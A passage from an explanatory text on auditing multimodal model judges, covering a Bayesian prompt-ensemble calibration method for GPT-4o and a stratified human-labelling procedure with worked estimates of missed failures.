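Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, tried to achieve this for GPT-4o as a judge of generated images. GPT-4o chose the better of two pictures under several differently worded prompts, and the method combined its probabilities. The weights of the prompts depended on the kind of image, since a prompt that works well for photographs may work badly for abstract art. The method has three steps:

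1. It sorts unlabelled images into groups by the similarity of their CLIP vectors.
2. It uses a small set of human choices, between 5 and 50 in the main experiment, to learn which prompts work best for each group.
3. For a new image, it weights the prompts according to how closely the image resembles each group.

This method reduced the expected calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 36% compared with a plain average over the prompts, and it raised F1 by 1.8%. People can then review the low-confidence verdicts and accept the rest at lower risk.

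However, calibration holds only on average. If a judge gives 1,000 verdicts with 90% confidence and 100 of them are wrong, it is well calibrated even if all 100 errors are about which way a dog is facing. Grouping images by CLIP similarity is unlikely to reveal this, because CLIP may put dogs facing left and dogs facing right in the same group. Zhang's examples, in which three models gave the same wrong answer with more than 99% confidence, would never be deferred to a person. Deferral therefore helps much less with errors that models share than with errors on cases where the judge has low confidence.

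### An audit procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for a pipeline that relies on a model judge:

1. Divide the target's outputs into groups by suspected failure, such as questions about direction, counting or unusual objects, and put the rest in a group of their own. Include outputs that the pipeline would normally discard.
2. Send the judge's low-confidence verdicts to people. If there are too many, have people label a random sample. Treat these outputs as a separate part of each group.
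3. From the remaining outputs in each group, draw one random sample of flagged outputs and another of passed outputs. Labels on the flagged outputs alone would reveal no misses. People should label both samples without seeing the verdicts.
4. Estimate each group's failure rate as the flagged rate times the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, plus the passed rate times the share of passed outputs that are wrong. Then add in the deferred outputs in proportion to their number.
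5. Work out the judge's sensitivity in each group, with an interval, and compare the groups.
6. Repeat the audit for each new target, and whenever the judge changes.

The estimate in step 4 uses the same information as PPI++ and does not require dividing by J. It also stays correct if people label a larger share of flagged outputs than of passed ones, as long as the two samples are weighted as described.

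Leaving deferral aside, the judge flags 1,040 of 10,000 suspect images from the earlier example and passes the other 8,960. People label 100 from each group and find about 87 wrong outputs among the flagged images and 23 among the passed. The estimated failure rate is 10.4% × 0.87 + 89.6% × 0.23, or about 30%, and the judge's sensitivity is also about 30%.

Without the weights, the judge would seem to have a sensitivity of 79% (87 of 110 errors caught) and a specificity of 86%. With these numbers, the Rogan–Gladen formula would give a failure rate of about −6%.

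For this group, it would be better to label more passed outputs and fewer flagged ones, because most of the uncertainty is about the failures the judge missed. A rough calculation gives the smallest margin of error when about 180 of the 200 labels go to passed outputs. At half a minute per label, 200 labels for each of two groups take a little over three hours, which is not long to spend to find that a failure rate that looked like 10% is actually 30%.

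Rare failures are much harder to audit. If people read 500 passed outputs and find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the share that are wrong is about 3/500, or 0.6%. In the first example, with 97,922 passed outputs, that limit allows for nearly 590 misses, when the true number is 20. Errors in the human labels also matter more, since even a 1% labelling error would produce more apparent misses than real ones.

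No correction can identify which individual outputs are wrong. Of the 3,000 failures among the 10,000 suspect images, the judge flagged 900, and the other 2,100 are among the 8,960 outputs it passed. The audit does show that the passed outputs are the place to search, because nearly one in four of them is wrong. People may already be able to recognise the pattern from the 23 misses they found in their sample.
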